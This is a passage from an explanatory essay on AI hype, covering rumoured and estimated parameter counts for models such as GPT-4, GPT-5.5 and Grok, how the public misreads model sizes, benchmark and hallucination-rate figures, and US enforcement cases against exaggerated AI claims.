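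Altman's second denial, in the January 2023 interview, was public and blunt. He added that people were "begging to be disappointed" and that they would be. Romero had the same worry, writing that viewers would sooner or later find GPT-4 less amazing than the picture suggested, and naming an AI winter as the extreme result.

Romero's apology is unusually frank about a writer's incentives. Romero recognised the Wired quotation as "a banger" before considering whether it was true, and assumed that anyone who came across the number later would trace it back to the article and find the correction. Few people did, or, as Romero put it, they preferred the "spicier" version. One reader had already complained that Romero built up hype at length before deflating it. Another reader, also a writer, admitted under the apology to spreading the figure and corrected three old posts.

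This case is strong evidence for premise 1 as it applies to commentators and one hardware seller, but weak evidence as it applies to OpenAI. The company did not publish the figure, and its chief executive denied it twice, although the rumour gave the company free publicity. One case also cannot show how common such chains are, since few people who start a rumour document it afterwards.

### OpenAI's silence about GPT-4

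OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 in the paper that introduced it. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the number of parameters and details of the training data and computation, citing competition and safety. The other leading American laboratories also keep the sizes of their best models secret.

This ended the 2021 contest over size among the leading developers, and with it some publicity that was true but uninformative. It also meant that nobody could settle an argument about a model's size by looking it up. Erdil's estimate puts GPT-4 at about 1.6 to 2 trillion parameters, which would make the rumoured figure at least 50 times too high. A method based on how many facts a model remembers, described below, first gave about 0.67 trillion. The two estimates differ almost threefold, even though the model had been in public use for three years.

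A published parameter count would have quickly ended the 100-trillion rumour, but withholding one does not prove an intention to mislead. Altman's denials were less informative than a count would have been, because they ruled out only that figure.

### Grok's announced sizes and released sizes

Unlike the heads of other large American developers, Elon Musk regularly announces the parameter counts of his company's models, the Grok series from xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. His announcements can therefore be compared with what users received.

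At an investment conference on 14 November 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, this was double the base size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies about 3 trillion each. Musk gave the new model a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do any intellectual task a person can, and promised it would be the smartest AI in the world by every measure. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

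On 8 April 2026, after that quarter had passed, Musk published a list of seven models in training at the company's Colossus 2 data centre: Imagine V2, two models of 1 trillion parameters, two of 1.5 trillion, one of 6 trillion and one of 10 trillion. He added, "Some catching up to do." Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2*, a collection of posts on the subject, reproduces the list.

He did not say which model would become Grok 5. But according to one post in the same collection, Grok 5 was "now expected" to get the 6-trillion model and then a 10-trillion one. The post presented two training runs as a product's specification, though either run might fail or change.

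The models that reached testers in 2026 were much smaller. On 28 June Musk announced that Grok 4.5 had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla. Its base model had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model then used for Grok on the social network X, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Musk also promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year.

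Musk had said Grok 4.7 would be released on 12 September, then said it needed a few more days. According to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), one likely reason was that reinforcement learning had penalised long answers too heavily, so the model gave up early on hard tasks and did not check its work properly. Adding parameters would not have fixed this. On 14 September Musk said Grok 4.8 had 2.5 trillion parameters and that he expected its pretraining to end that week, with reinforcement learning to follow.

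On 10 November Musk announced that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), he explained that the team had rewritten its training software, which took longer than expected. When asked that day whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, he said no and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, but thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months.

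| Model | Parameters, from Musk's statements | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | about 3 trillion each | Released in 2025 |
| Model in use on X in mid-2026 | 0.5 trillion | In public use |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | In private testing from June 2026 |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | Several versions in beta testing |
| Unnamed model | 6 trillion | In training in April, not released |
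| Unnamed model | 10 trillion | In training in April, not released |

The sizes did not rise steadily. The model on X in mid-2026 had about a sixth as many parameters as Grok 4, its predecessor. Any of Musk's followers who judged progress by size would have concluded that xAI had gone sharply backwards.

Musk's figures are better founded than the GPT-4 rumour, because he was describing his own company's plans and presented them as plans. 新智元 also cites a SpaceX filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to which Colossus 2 was training Grok 5 while supplying computing power to Anthropic. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in such filings, so the training run was very probably real. The release date and the promise about ability went beyond the evidence. The date had slipped by about a year, and nobody can check the promise until the model appears.

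### Ten trillion for Claude Mythos

In spring 2026 people on social media also said that Claude Mythos, a new and very capable model from Anthropic, had 10 trillion parameters. Anthropic had not published the model's size, and no document or measurement supported the figure.

In April, after Musk posted his list, a post in the Band Protocol collection concluded that he was training a 10-trillion-parameter Grok to beat Anthropic and that his company "should have a claude mythos-level model in ~4 months". That conclusion holds only if models of equal size have equal ability and the training run goes to plan. The four months ended in August, but in November Musk was still calling Grok 4.8 weaker than Opus 5.5.

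The figure is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with what Anthropic has since revealed about computation. If Mythos had 10 trillion parameters and used one in eight of them for each token, training it would take about 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even at the 2022 rule's modest 20 tokens per active parameter. That is almost twice the level that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below. Mythos could be one of the exceptions, or it could use a much smaller share of its parameters for each token.

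### Estimating a hidden size from obscure facts

Outsiders can try to estimate a model's size by asking it questions, even if its maker will not discuss the figure. In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, published a method for doing this called Incompressible Knowledge Probes. A model can work out a sum from a general rule, but it needs parameters to store facts that no rule can supply, such as the year an obscure bridge opened.

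Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from familiar facts to very obscure ones. Six reference models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. A question belongs in tier 3, for instance, if the third reference model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. In the first version of the paper, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half points for some partial answers. A model's score *A* is the average of its seven tier scores.

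Li gave the test to 89 openly available models whose sizes are known and fitted a straight line to the results, with the size *N* in billions of parameters:

$$A = 0.147 \log_{10} N + 0.132$$

On this line a model ten times larger scores 0.147 more. Solving for *N* turns any model's score into an estimated size:

$$N = 10^{(A - 0.132)/0.147}$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.719. Subtracting 0.132 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.99, for an estimate of 10<sup>3.99</sup> billion parameters, or about 9,800 billion. With less rounding, Li got 9,659 billion, and people on Twitter shared the claim that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters.

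Because the line is so flat, a small difference in score produces a large difference in estimated size. If *A* changes by 0.05, the estimate changes by a factor of 10<sup>0.05/0.147</sup>, or about 2.2. On this test, a change of 0.05 corresponds to answering 70 of the 1,400 questions correctly instead of refusing them. With 70 fewer correct answers, the estimate for GPT-5.5 would have been about 4.4 trillion parameters, and with 70 more, about 21 trillion.

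Li's paper gave a range for GPT-5.5 of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters and described its estimates as "effective knowledge capacity", meaning the size of an open model that would store as much knowledge. People who shared the headline number left out both the range and this description. The largest open model in the fit had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate also depended on the linear trend continuing to six times that size.

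### How 9.7 trillion became 1.5 trillion

Within weeks, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran Li's code for *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found two problems that changed the result. One was that the code replaced every negative tier score with zero, although Li had written that these scores could fall below zero.

For example, if a small model gets 20 questions right in a hard tier, gets 120 wrong and refuses 60, its tier score should be (20 − 120)/200, or −0.5, but the code recorded 0. Small models guess wrongly more often than large ones, so this raised their scores the most. The fitted line became flatter as a result, so the same high score gave a much larger estimated size.

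The other problem was the questions. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about individual researchers, many of whom share a name with someone else. One question asked when Oxford University was founded, which has no clear answer because teaching there dates back to at least 1096 and the royal charter to 1248. Another, about the highest peak in Bangladesh, relied on an answer that later surveys had overturned.

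After removing these questions and the floor at zero, Sturgeon and Chan estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. They warned against trusting that number either. Its range was 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, proportionally wider than Li's, and they took the sixfold drop in the estimate as a sign that the method depends too much on scoring choices. The table shows estimates by both methods, in billions of parameters, for three models with public sizes and three with undisclosed sizes.

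| Model | Published size | Li's first version | Sturgeon and Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | undisclosed | 4,042 | 1,132 |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 4,088 | 1,330 |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 9,659 | 1,458 |

Li's first version estimated Kimi K2.5 at three times its actual size, partly because Kimi was one of the six reference models used to sort the questions, which gave it an advantage on them. The corrected version's estimate was a third too small. Both versions gave clearly different sizes for the two DeepSeek models, which have the same number of parameters.

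A reader of the reanalysis objected that removing the floor was no more correct than keeping it, since any scoring formula is arbitrary, and that removing it made the line fit the models of known size less well. The fit did get worse, as the share of the variation in scores that size explains fell from 92% to 82%. Musk's figures also lend the first version some support. That version put Grok 4 at 3.2 trillion parameters, close to the 3 trillion that his statements imply, and Grok 4.20 at 542 billion, close to the 500 billion given in one post in the Band Protocol collection. But the model wrote out its reasoning before answering in the test that produced the Grok 4.20 estimate, and without the reasoning the estimate fell to 110 billion.

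Li's reply to the critics shows that a good fit to models of known size cannot settle the size of other models. Li listed results under different rules for wrong answers, with and without the floor, using either all the open models or only the mixture-of-experts ones. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Several rules fitted the open models about equally well but gave widely different estimates for GPT-5.5, because it lay beyond the range of the data. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reference model with the largest built-in advantage, the estimates ranged from 6.4 to 40.8 trillion, and one variant that used only questions from the database Wikidata gave about 163 trillion.

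Li agreed that it was not honest to give a single number and that the paper should have reported a range. An AI agent and a coding assistant had generated the paper, the code and the website in about four days, and nobody else had reviewed them before publication. The paper's method had produced the most widely shared figure for the size of OpenAI's newest model, but Li considered the method an early experiment and wrote of having released the paper "knowing it was premature".

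Parts of the work held up. Sturgeon and Chan tested Li's finding that models of a given size recalled no more obscure facts in 2026 than in 2023, and confirmed it in every check they ran. Over the same period, models of a given size became much better at tests of reasoning. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters, though Sturgeon and Chan think the statistics exaggerate the difference.

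Li's later version of the paper removes the faulty questions. It also drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the question of a floor irrelevant. The fit uses 93 open models. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the actual size and 86% were within a factor of 3. Li now gives size ranges for the secret models and describes the method as deliberately coarse.

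It also acknowledges that no scoring rule can remove the problem of refusals. Companies train some models to decline questions when they are unsure, and a refusal counts the same as not knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on one of the harder tiers it refused 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model. At the new version's slope of 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, the 21.5-point gap would make the newer model look more than 20 times smaller.

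## Why the limits of AI are hard to explain to non-specialists

Premise 2 of the argument is that non-specialists take size figures, such as the 9.7 trillion parameters attributed to GPT-5.5, as measures of what a system can do. This is plausible, because surveys have found that many people have a mistaken idea of how chatbots work, but the surveys offer much less evidence about how people interpret size figures.

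### What people think a chatbot does

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports on a survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, that asked people what happens when they put a question to a tool like ChatGPT. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that the system guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly.

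Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could easily take a trillion parameters to mean a trillion stored answers, and would struggle to explain why a chatbot with so many of them makes things up. The belief has some basis, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply.

In a survey of American adults, 49% of language model users thought the models were smarter than themselves (Rainie, 2025, *Close encounters of the AI kind*). This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the models beat most people on many exams, unless people assume that a system that beats them on exams is also better at everything else.

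Neither result involves parameter counts. Researchers could easily test premise 2 directly by describing Gopher and Chinchilla to volunteers by size alone, asking which model does better on an exam, and counting how many pick Gopher. Without a result like that, the evidence for the premise is indirect. Millions of people saw the charts with the dot and the disc, but view counts don't show what those people believed.

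Both surveys questioned the general public, so what journalists and investors understand has to be guessed from what they write and buy. Articles are a fair guide, but investments are a poor one, because an investor can recognize that a figure for a model's size is misleading and still expect the company to profit from it.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell traces excessive optimism about AI to four fallacies, and argues that experts commit them too.

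One difficulty is that people treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Commentators said this of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and later of GPT-3. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Melanie Mitchell used Deep Blue and GPT-3 as examples in 2021. Deep Blue could only play chess, but GPT-3's successors write software and prove theorems. Success at a narrow task is therefore weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence, though it is sometimes a real step.

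People assume that the tasks they find easy or hard are also easy or hard for a machine. DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains" when their program AlphaGo mastered it. Gary Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for a machine, because charades requires acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking.

A third source of error is describing what programs do in human words. In 1976 Drew McDermott criticised researchers who named a part of their program "UNDERSTAND", calling such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested they name it "G0034" instead and then try to convince people that it understood anything. Mitchell finds the same fault in the names of tests. After machines beat human scores on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", one headline announced that computers were getting better than humans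 at reading. The tests covered only narrow forms of the skill, and a program could often pass by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions.

The last fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and could exist without a body. Mitchell's extreme example is the idea that people will one day "upload" their brains to computers. Comparing parameters with synapses depends on a similar assumption.

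### Parameters and synapses

Cerebras compared parameters to synapses when advertising its 2021 computer. The comparison has some basis, because both affect how strongly one unit in a network influences another, and both change with learning.

Comparisons between AI models and brains break down when they count one parameter as one synapse. A parameter is a single number that normally stays fixed after training, while a synapse's strength varies from moment to moment with recent activity, depends on the timing of signals, and keeps changing throughout life. Nobody knows how many parameters it would take to reproduce a synapse. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) needed an artificial network five to eight layers deep to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a single nerve cell from the cortex.

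Comparing a model's parameters to the brain's synapses is also misleading because the number of connections does not determine ability. The neurologist Peter Huttenlocher found in 1979 that synapses in the human frontal cortex are densest at one to two years of age, about 50% above the adult average. Toddlers are not more capable than adults, because ability depends on what the connections have learned. Similarly, the language model Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher largely because it was trained on more text. The brain also uses many of its synapses for seeing, balancing and moving a body, which a text model does not do.

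Comparing a model's parameters to the brain's synapses can make the model look too weak as well as too strong. By this measure, Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, is about 1% the size of a human brain. Anyone who trusted the ratio would expect it to be nearly useless, yet it writes fluent prose and working programs.

### Do human words mislead?

Researchers have tested the effect of describing AI in human terms more directly than the effect of quoting figures for model size. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American volunteers seven or eight pages of articles about AI and compared their opinions before and after. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same passage with "the mechanisms behind them" in place of those words. A similar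 pair of texts covered online shops' recommendation systems, and a separate group read warnings of catastrophe. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 responses remained.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. For the warnings, the factor was about 147,000 in favour of a change in people's view of AI's impact on society. For human wording, with both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference on every measure except one, where it was inconclusive. For language models alone, the researchers found weak evidence that human wording affected one measure out of thirteen, people's view of whether AI will match human teachers.

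The volunteers read for less than an hour, and Hou and colleagues note that small effects could build up over years. The researchers asked about responsibility, jobs, safety testing and the future, but not about what a system can do today, which is the subject of premise 2. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) also reports an effect, finding that such presentation changes which mental capacities people attribute to the models. The two results are compatible because presenting a program as a companion changes the content of the message, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only its wording.

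According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), computer science papers increasingly describe AI in human terms, news coverage amplifies this language, and the public increasingly sees AI as human-like. The coverage may have caused this change in perception, or the chatbots themselves may have, by conversing in the first person.

If Hou and colleagues are right, it matters more for an editor to correct a false claim about what an AI model can do than to replace "thinks" with "computes".

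### A single score and uneven ability

According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-6 Astra has, so the public gets test scores for its newest models instead of sizes. Scores are much better evidence of ability, but testing firms usually condense them into one number that fits in a headline.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an "Intelligence Index". The October version is a weighted average that gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model that scores 60 in all four areas and another that scores 90, 30, 60 and 60 would both have an index of 60, but the second would be a poor choice for a customer who needs the skill on which it scored 30.

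Real models differ less dramatically, but their order can still change with the skill being tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model scored highest overall on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over its predecessor on the company's Intelligence Index but did not improve on its index of coding agents.

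AI's uneven abilities are hard to explain because people's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove a theorem can also count the mugs on a table, so nobody checks. Researchers call the uneven pattern in AI the "jagged frontier". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, measures AI's weak spots with 544 questions that are easy for people. Its title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. One of the easy questions shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

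The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models several times on each question. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and given four chances, they solved a version of every problem. When the researchers counted a group only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%. The researchers call the best a model can do its ceiling and what it does reliably its floor. The gap between the two ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

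Stricter scoring inevitably lowers results somewhat. If a model is right on 97% of tries and its errors fall at random, it has about an 89% chance (0.97<sup>4</sup>) of being right four times in a row, and about a 61% chance (0.97<sup>16</sup>) of being right sixteen times in a row. The real errors were concentrated, with 73% of wrong answers coming from questions that depended on seeing an image correctly. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less on those questions than on text questions.

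Both "AI scores 98% on easy questions" and "the best AI still fails easy questions" are accurate headlines for this paper, and the measures behind them are easy to confuse. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, says at the top of the article that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". That figure comes from the 7.6% of question groups in which GPT-6.2 Astra was not perfectly consistent. Its share of wrong answers was much lower.

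The exam does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use either. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong and the failure would look absurd to the public. This method is good for finding weak spots, but it makes them look more common than they are.

### What a 59% hallucination rate means

"Hallucination" is the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, a "hallucination rate" of 59%. Many readers would conclude that 59 of every 100 answers are made up, and they would be wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the web page for the test, gives the definition:

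$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know.

Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Of the other 40, it gives wrong answers to 59%, or about 24, and on the remaining 16 it is partly right or declines to answer. It has then given a wrong answer to about 24% of all the questions. If it declined all 16, it gave 84 answers, of which about 29% were wrong. The figures 59%, 24% and 29% all describe the same performance.

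The 60 is an assumption. If the model got 90 right, the same hallucination rate would mean only 6 wrong answers. The table applies the calculation to this example and to four real models. The figures for the 2025 models come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test.

| Model | Right, out of 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
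|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 26% | 22 | 62 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 64% | 39 | 22 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39 | 81% | 49 | 12 |
| Invented example | 60 | 59% | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79 | about 57% | 12 | 9 |

Two published figures give the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2. It got 79% of questions right, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of questions, or about 57% of those it did not get right. This rate was more than twice that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, but Fable 5.2 gave about half as many wrong answers. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis replaced many of the questions in 2026, removing those that had become too easy. It warns that most models now score lower because of this change, not because they have got worse.

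The hallucination rate measures a real fault. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, yet a model with a rate of 59% answers wrongly more often than it declines to answer. Jackson and colleagues designed the net score to penalise wrong guesses, since most exams for AI reward lucky ones and give no credit for admitting ignorance. But the questions are so hard that only an expert in the field should know the answers, and the model cannot search the web, so even the 24% in the example would be a poor guide to how often a chatbot misleads someone who asks about a recipe.

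Other companies use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later that day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. A jump from 2% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is hard to believe, so the two companies are almost certainly measuring different things. Someone who saw only the two headlines could conclude that OpenAI's models had become thirty times less truthful in one autumn.

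### How to describe a model accurately

Wilson advises researchers who talk to journalists to explain what a word like "predict" or "reason" means in context, and to use a plainer word if there is one. Language researchers have long said that a program "predicts" a label for a text without implying any thought, but an outsider may reasonably suppose that predicting requires understanding. Wilson also warns against pedantry, since people talk about lamps and umbrellas as if they had minds. He suggests accepting the shorthand as natural, pointing out that it is shorthand, and then explaining the limits. When a test score comes up, the researcher should describe the test.

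This is sensible advice, but Wilson did not test it in experiments, and he concedes that one careful researcher is unlikely to change public opinion.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, sometimes with a range and sometimes with only a verbal warning that the number was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words. A company or newspaper that prints a range, such as "between 3 and 29 trillion" for GPT-5.5, should therefore lose little trust. The range has to be in the headline, because people who shared Li's estimate left out the range given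 in the paper.

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The more human wording seems to have made people more careful, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against using human words for AI.

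Examples of specific tasks are usually clearer to non-specialists than overall scores. A reader learns more about a model from "It sometimes miscounts the mugs in a photograph" than from "85.8% family consistency", and can see what to check before relying on the model to count stock in a warehouse. But one vivid failure can seem typical, so the example needs to include how often the model fails this way.

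Here is an invented sentence of the kind that often appears in the press:

> With one trillion parameters, the new model understands medicine like a doctor.

"With" implies that the size causes the ability. "Understands" is a wishful mnemonic, and "like a doctor" extends a result on some unnamed test to a whole profession. If the evidence was an exam of 100 questions, an accurate version might be:

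> The new model, which has one trillion parameters, got 82 of 100 medical exam questions right and 11 wrong.

The reader can work out that the model declined or only partly answered the other seven. The sentence is seven words longer, and an editor short of space could cut the clause about parameters without losing any information about what the model can do.

### Limits that go out of date

Experts who stress what AI cannot do also mislead people, because the limits keep changing. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Its makers have crossed out "Still Surpasses" in its subtitle, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". They have also crossed out the statement that their human volunteers, who averaged 83.7%, outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable with 81.9%. There were only nine volunteers, so the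 human lead was always uncertain.

In January 2026, the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* said that language models "don't really learn" and that there is "nothing underneath" their language. Around that time, Google's Gemini 3 scored 48.4% on the exam, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. That would be a failing mark in school, but few people could answer nearly half of these expert questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. A reader who took "failing" at face value would have been poorly prepared for AI's progress over the rest of the year.

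The public can also underrate AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. People who underrate AI are not heading for the disappointment that is supposed to cause an AI winter. But an expert who announces a permanent limit and is proved wrong within the year loses credibility, as a salesman who overpromises does, and the audience may then ignore sound warnings.

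The same University of Sydney article quotes a warning that has lasted better. "Humanity's Last Exam" states that a high score on its test would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest "autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". This stays true however well the models do, because it describes what the test measures. A claim such as "AI cannot count objects in a picture" may be false by the time someone reads it, but it would not go out of date if it were written as "in November 2026 the best models still miscounted objects in some pictures".

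## Overstated claims about ability, and whether the models fell short

Since the leading American developers stopped publishing parameter counts, they have advertised their models' abilities. Under premise 1, these claims also go beyond the evidence, and under premise 3, the systems then visibly fall short. Testing either premise requires a definition of overstatement that doesn't depend on hindsight, because a forecast's outcome doesn't show whether it was honest or reckless.

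### What counts as an overstated claim

Thais defines AI hype as any claim about a system's performance or ability, or any description of it, that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means well-designed, reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment and are described precisely. Theoretical support means that the claim can be proved with mathematics or statistics.

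That standard suits research papers but is too strict for public statements. Nobody can run a reproducible experiment on a model that does not exist yet, so every forecast about AI would count as hype, even those that were cautious or proved right.

An overstated claim is a public statement about a system's size or ability that goes beyond the evidence its maker has or shows. Whether a claim is overstated depends on the evidence available when it was made, not on later events. It also depends on how confident the claim is, since "will" needs more support than "may". If a company keeps good evidence private, its claim may be sound, but outsiders cannot tell. In August 2025, for example, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them.

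Some overstated claims are false statements about something that already exists. If a firm says its software takes customers' orders when its staff are typing them in, the claim is false however good the software later becomes.

A selective demonstration uses a real result to suggest more than the result supports. Thais mentions that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on the image-recognition test ImageNet in 2015 to get a better figure for its marketing. The rules allowed two submissions a week, but Baidu's team used about 30 accounts to make about 200 submissions in about six months. The extra attempts let the team keep whatever worked on those images, so the final score exaggerated how well the system would do on new ones.

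A forecast is unsupported when it is more confident about a future ability than the evidence justifies. Thais quotes Elon Musk's 2015 statement that self-driving was "almost" a solved problem. Forecasts like this are hard to refute when they have no date.

Ordinary sales talk is usually too vague to check. For example, OpenAI's heading for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra was "A new generation of intelligence". No test could contradict that, so it is not an overstated claim, although it may still lead buyers to overestimate the product.

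A forecast made in good faith is harder to classify. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative American site Townhall, reports that Hinton has admitted the forecast was wrong. AI has made radiologists more productive without eliminating their jobs. Nothing suggests that Hinton was insincere, but his claim was overstated because "completely obvious" went beyond the evidence. Neural networks were getting very good at classifying images in 2016, while radiologists also talk to doctors, plan examinations and judge scans in the light of a patient's history. A claim that deep learning might replace radiologists could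 have been wrong without being overstated.

Bold forecasts can also come true. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress by AI in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw this progress. Success alone does not show that his forecast was justified. The best evidence for it was that two companies' models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that same month. Olympiad problems have known answers, so the result supported a serious chance of research breakthroughs but not certainty. Marcus also went beyond the evidence, because nothing then known ruled out such progress.

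### Where American law draws the line

Two US agencies have brought most of the cases against "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating what a company does with AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deals with what companies tell investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) with what they tell customers. The SEC announced its first two penalties in March 2024. The FTC followed in September with five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, describes AI washing as widespread but finds that it coexists with genuine breakthroughs.

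| Case | What the company claimed | What the agency found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, March 2024) | It used machine learning on clients' own data to choose investments | It had no such system | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (SEC, March 2024) | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay (FTC, September 2024) | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
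| Presto Automation (SEC, January 2025) | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | The great majority of orders needed human help | No fine |
| accessiBe (FTC, January 2025) | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | It could not | $1 million payment |
| Nate's founder (SEC and Justice Department, April 2025) | The app's AI completed online purchases by itself | Contract workers made the purchases, and the automation rate was effectively zero | Criminal charges and a civil suit |
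| Workado (FTC, April 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | No fine, but Workado must have evidence for future claims |

Nearly all these claims were about what a product could already do, so an investigator could check them. The penalties in the table total about $1.6 million, which is small compared with the more than $40 million Nate raised from investors. The criminal charges against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, are a stronger deterrent, although they were allegations when prosecutors announced them.

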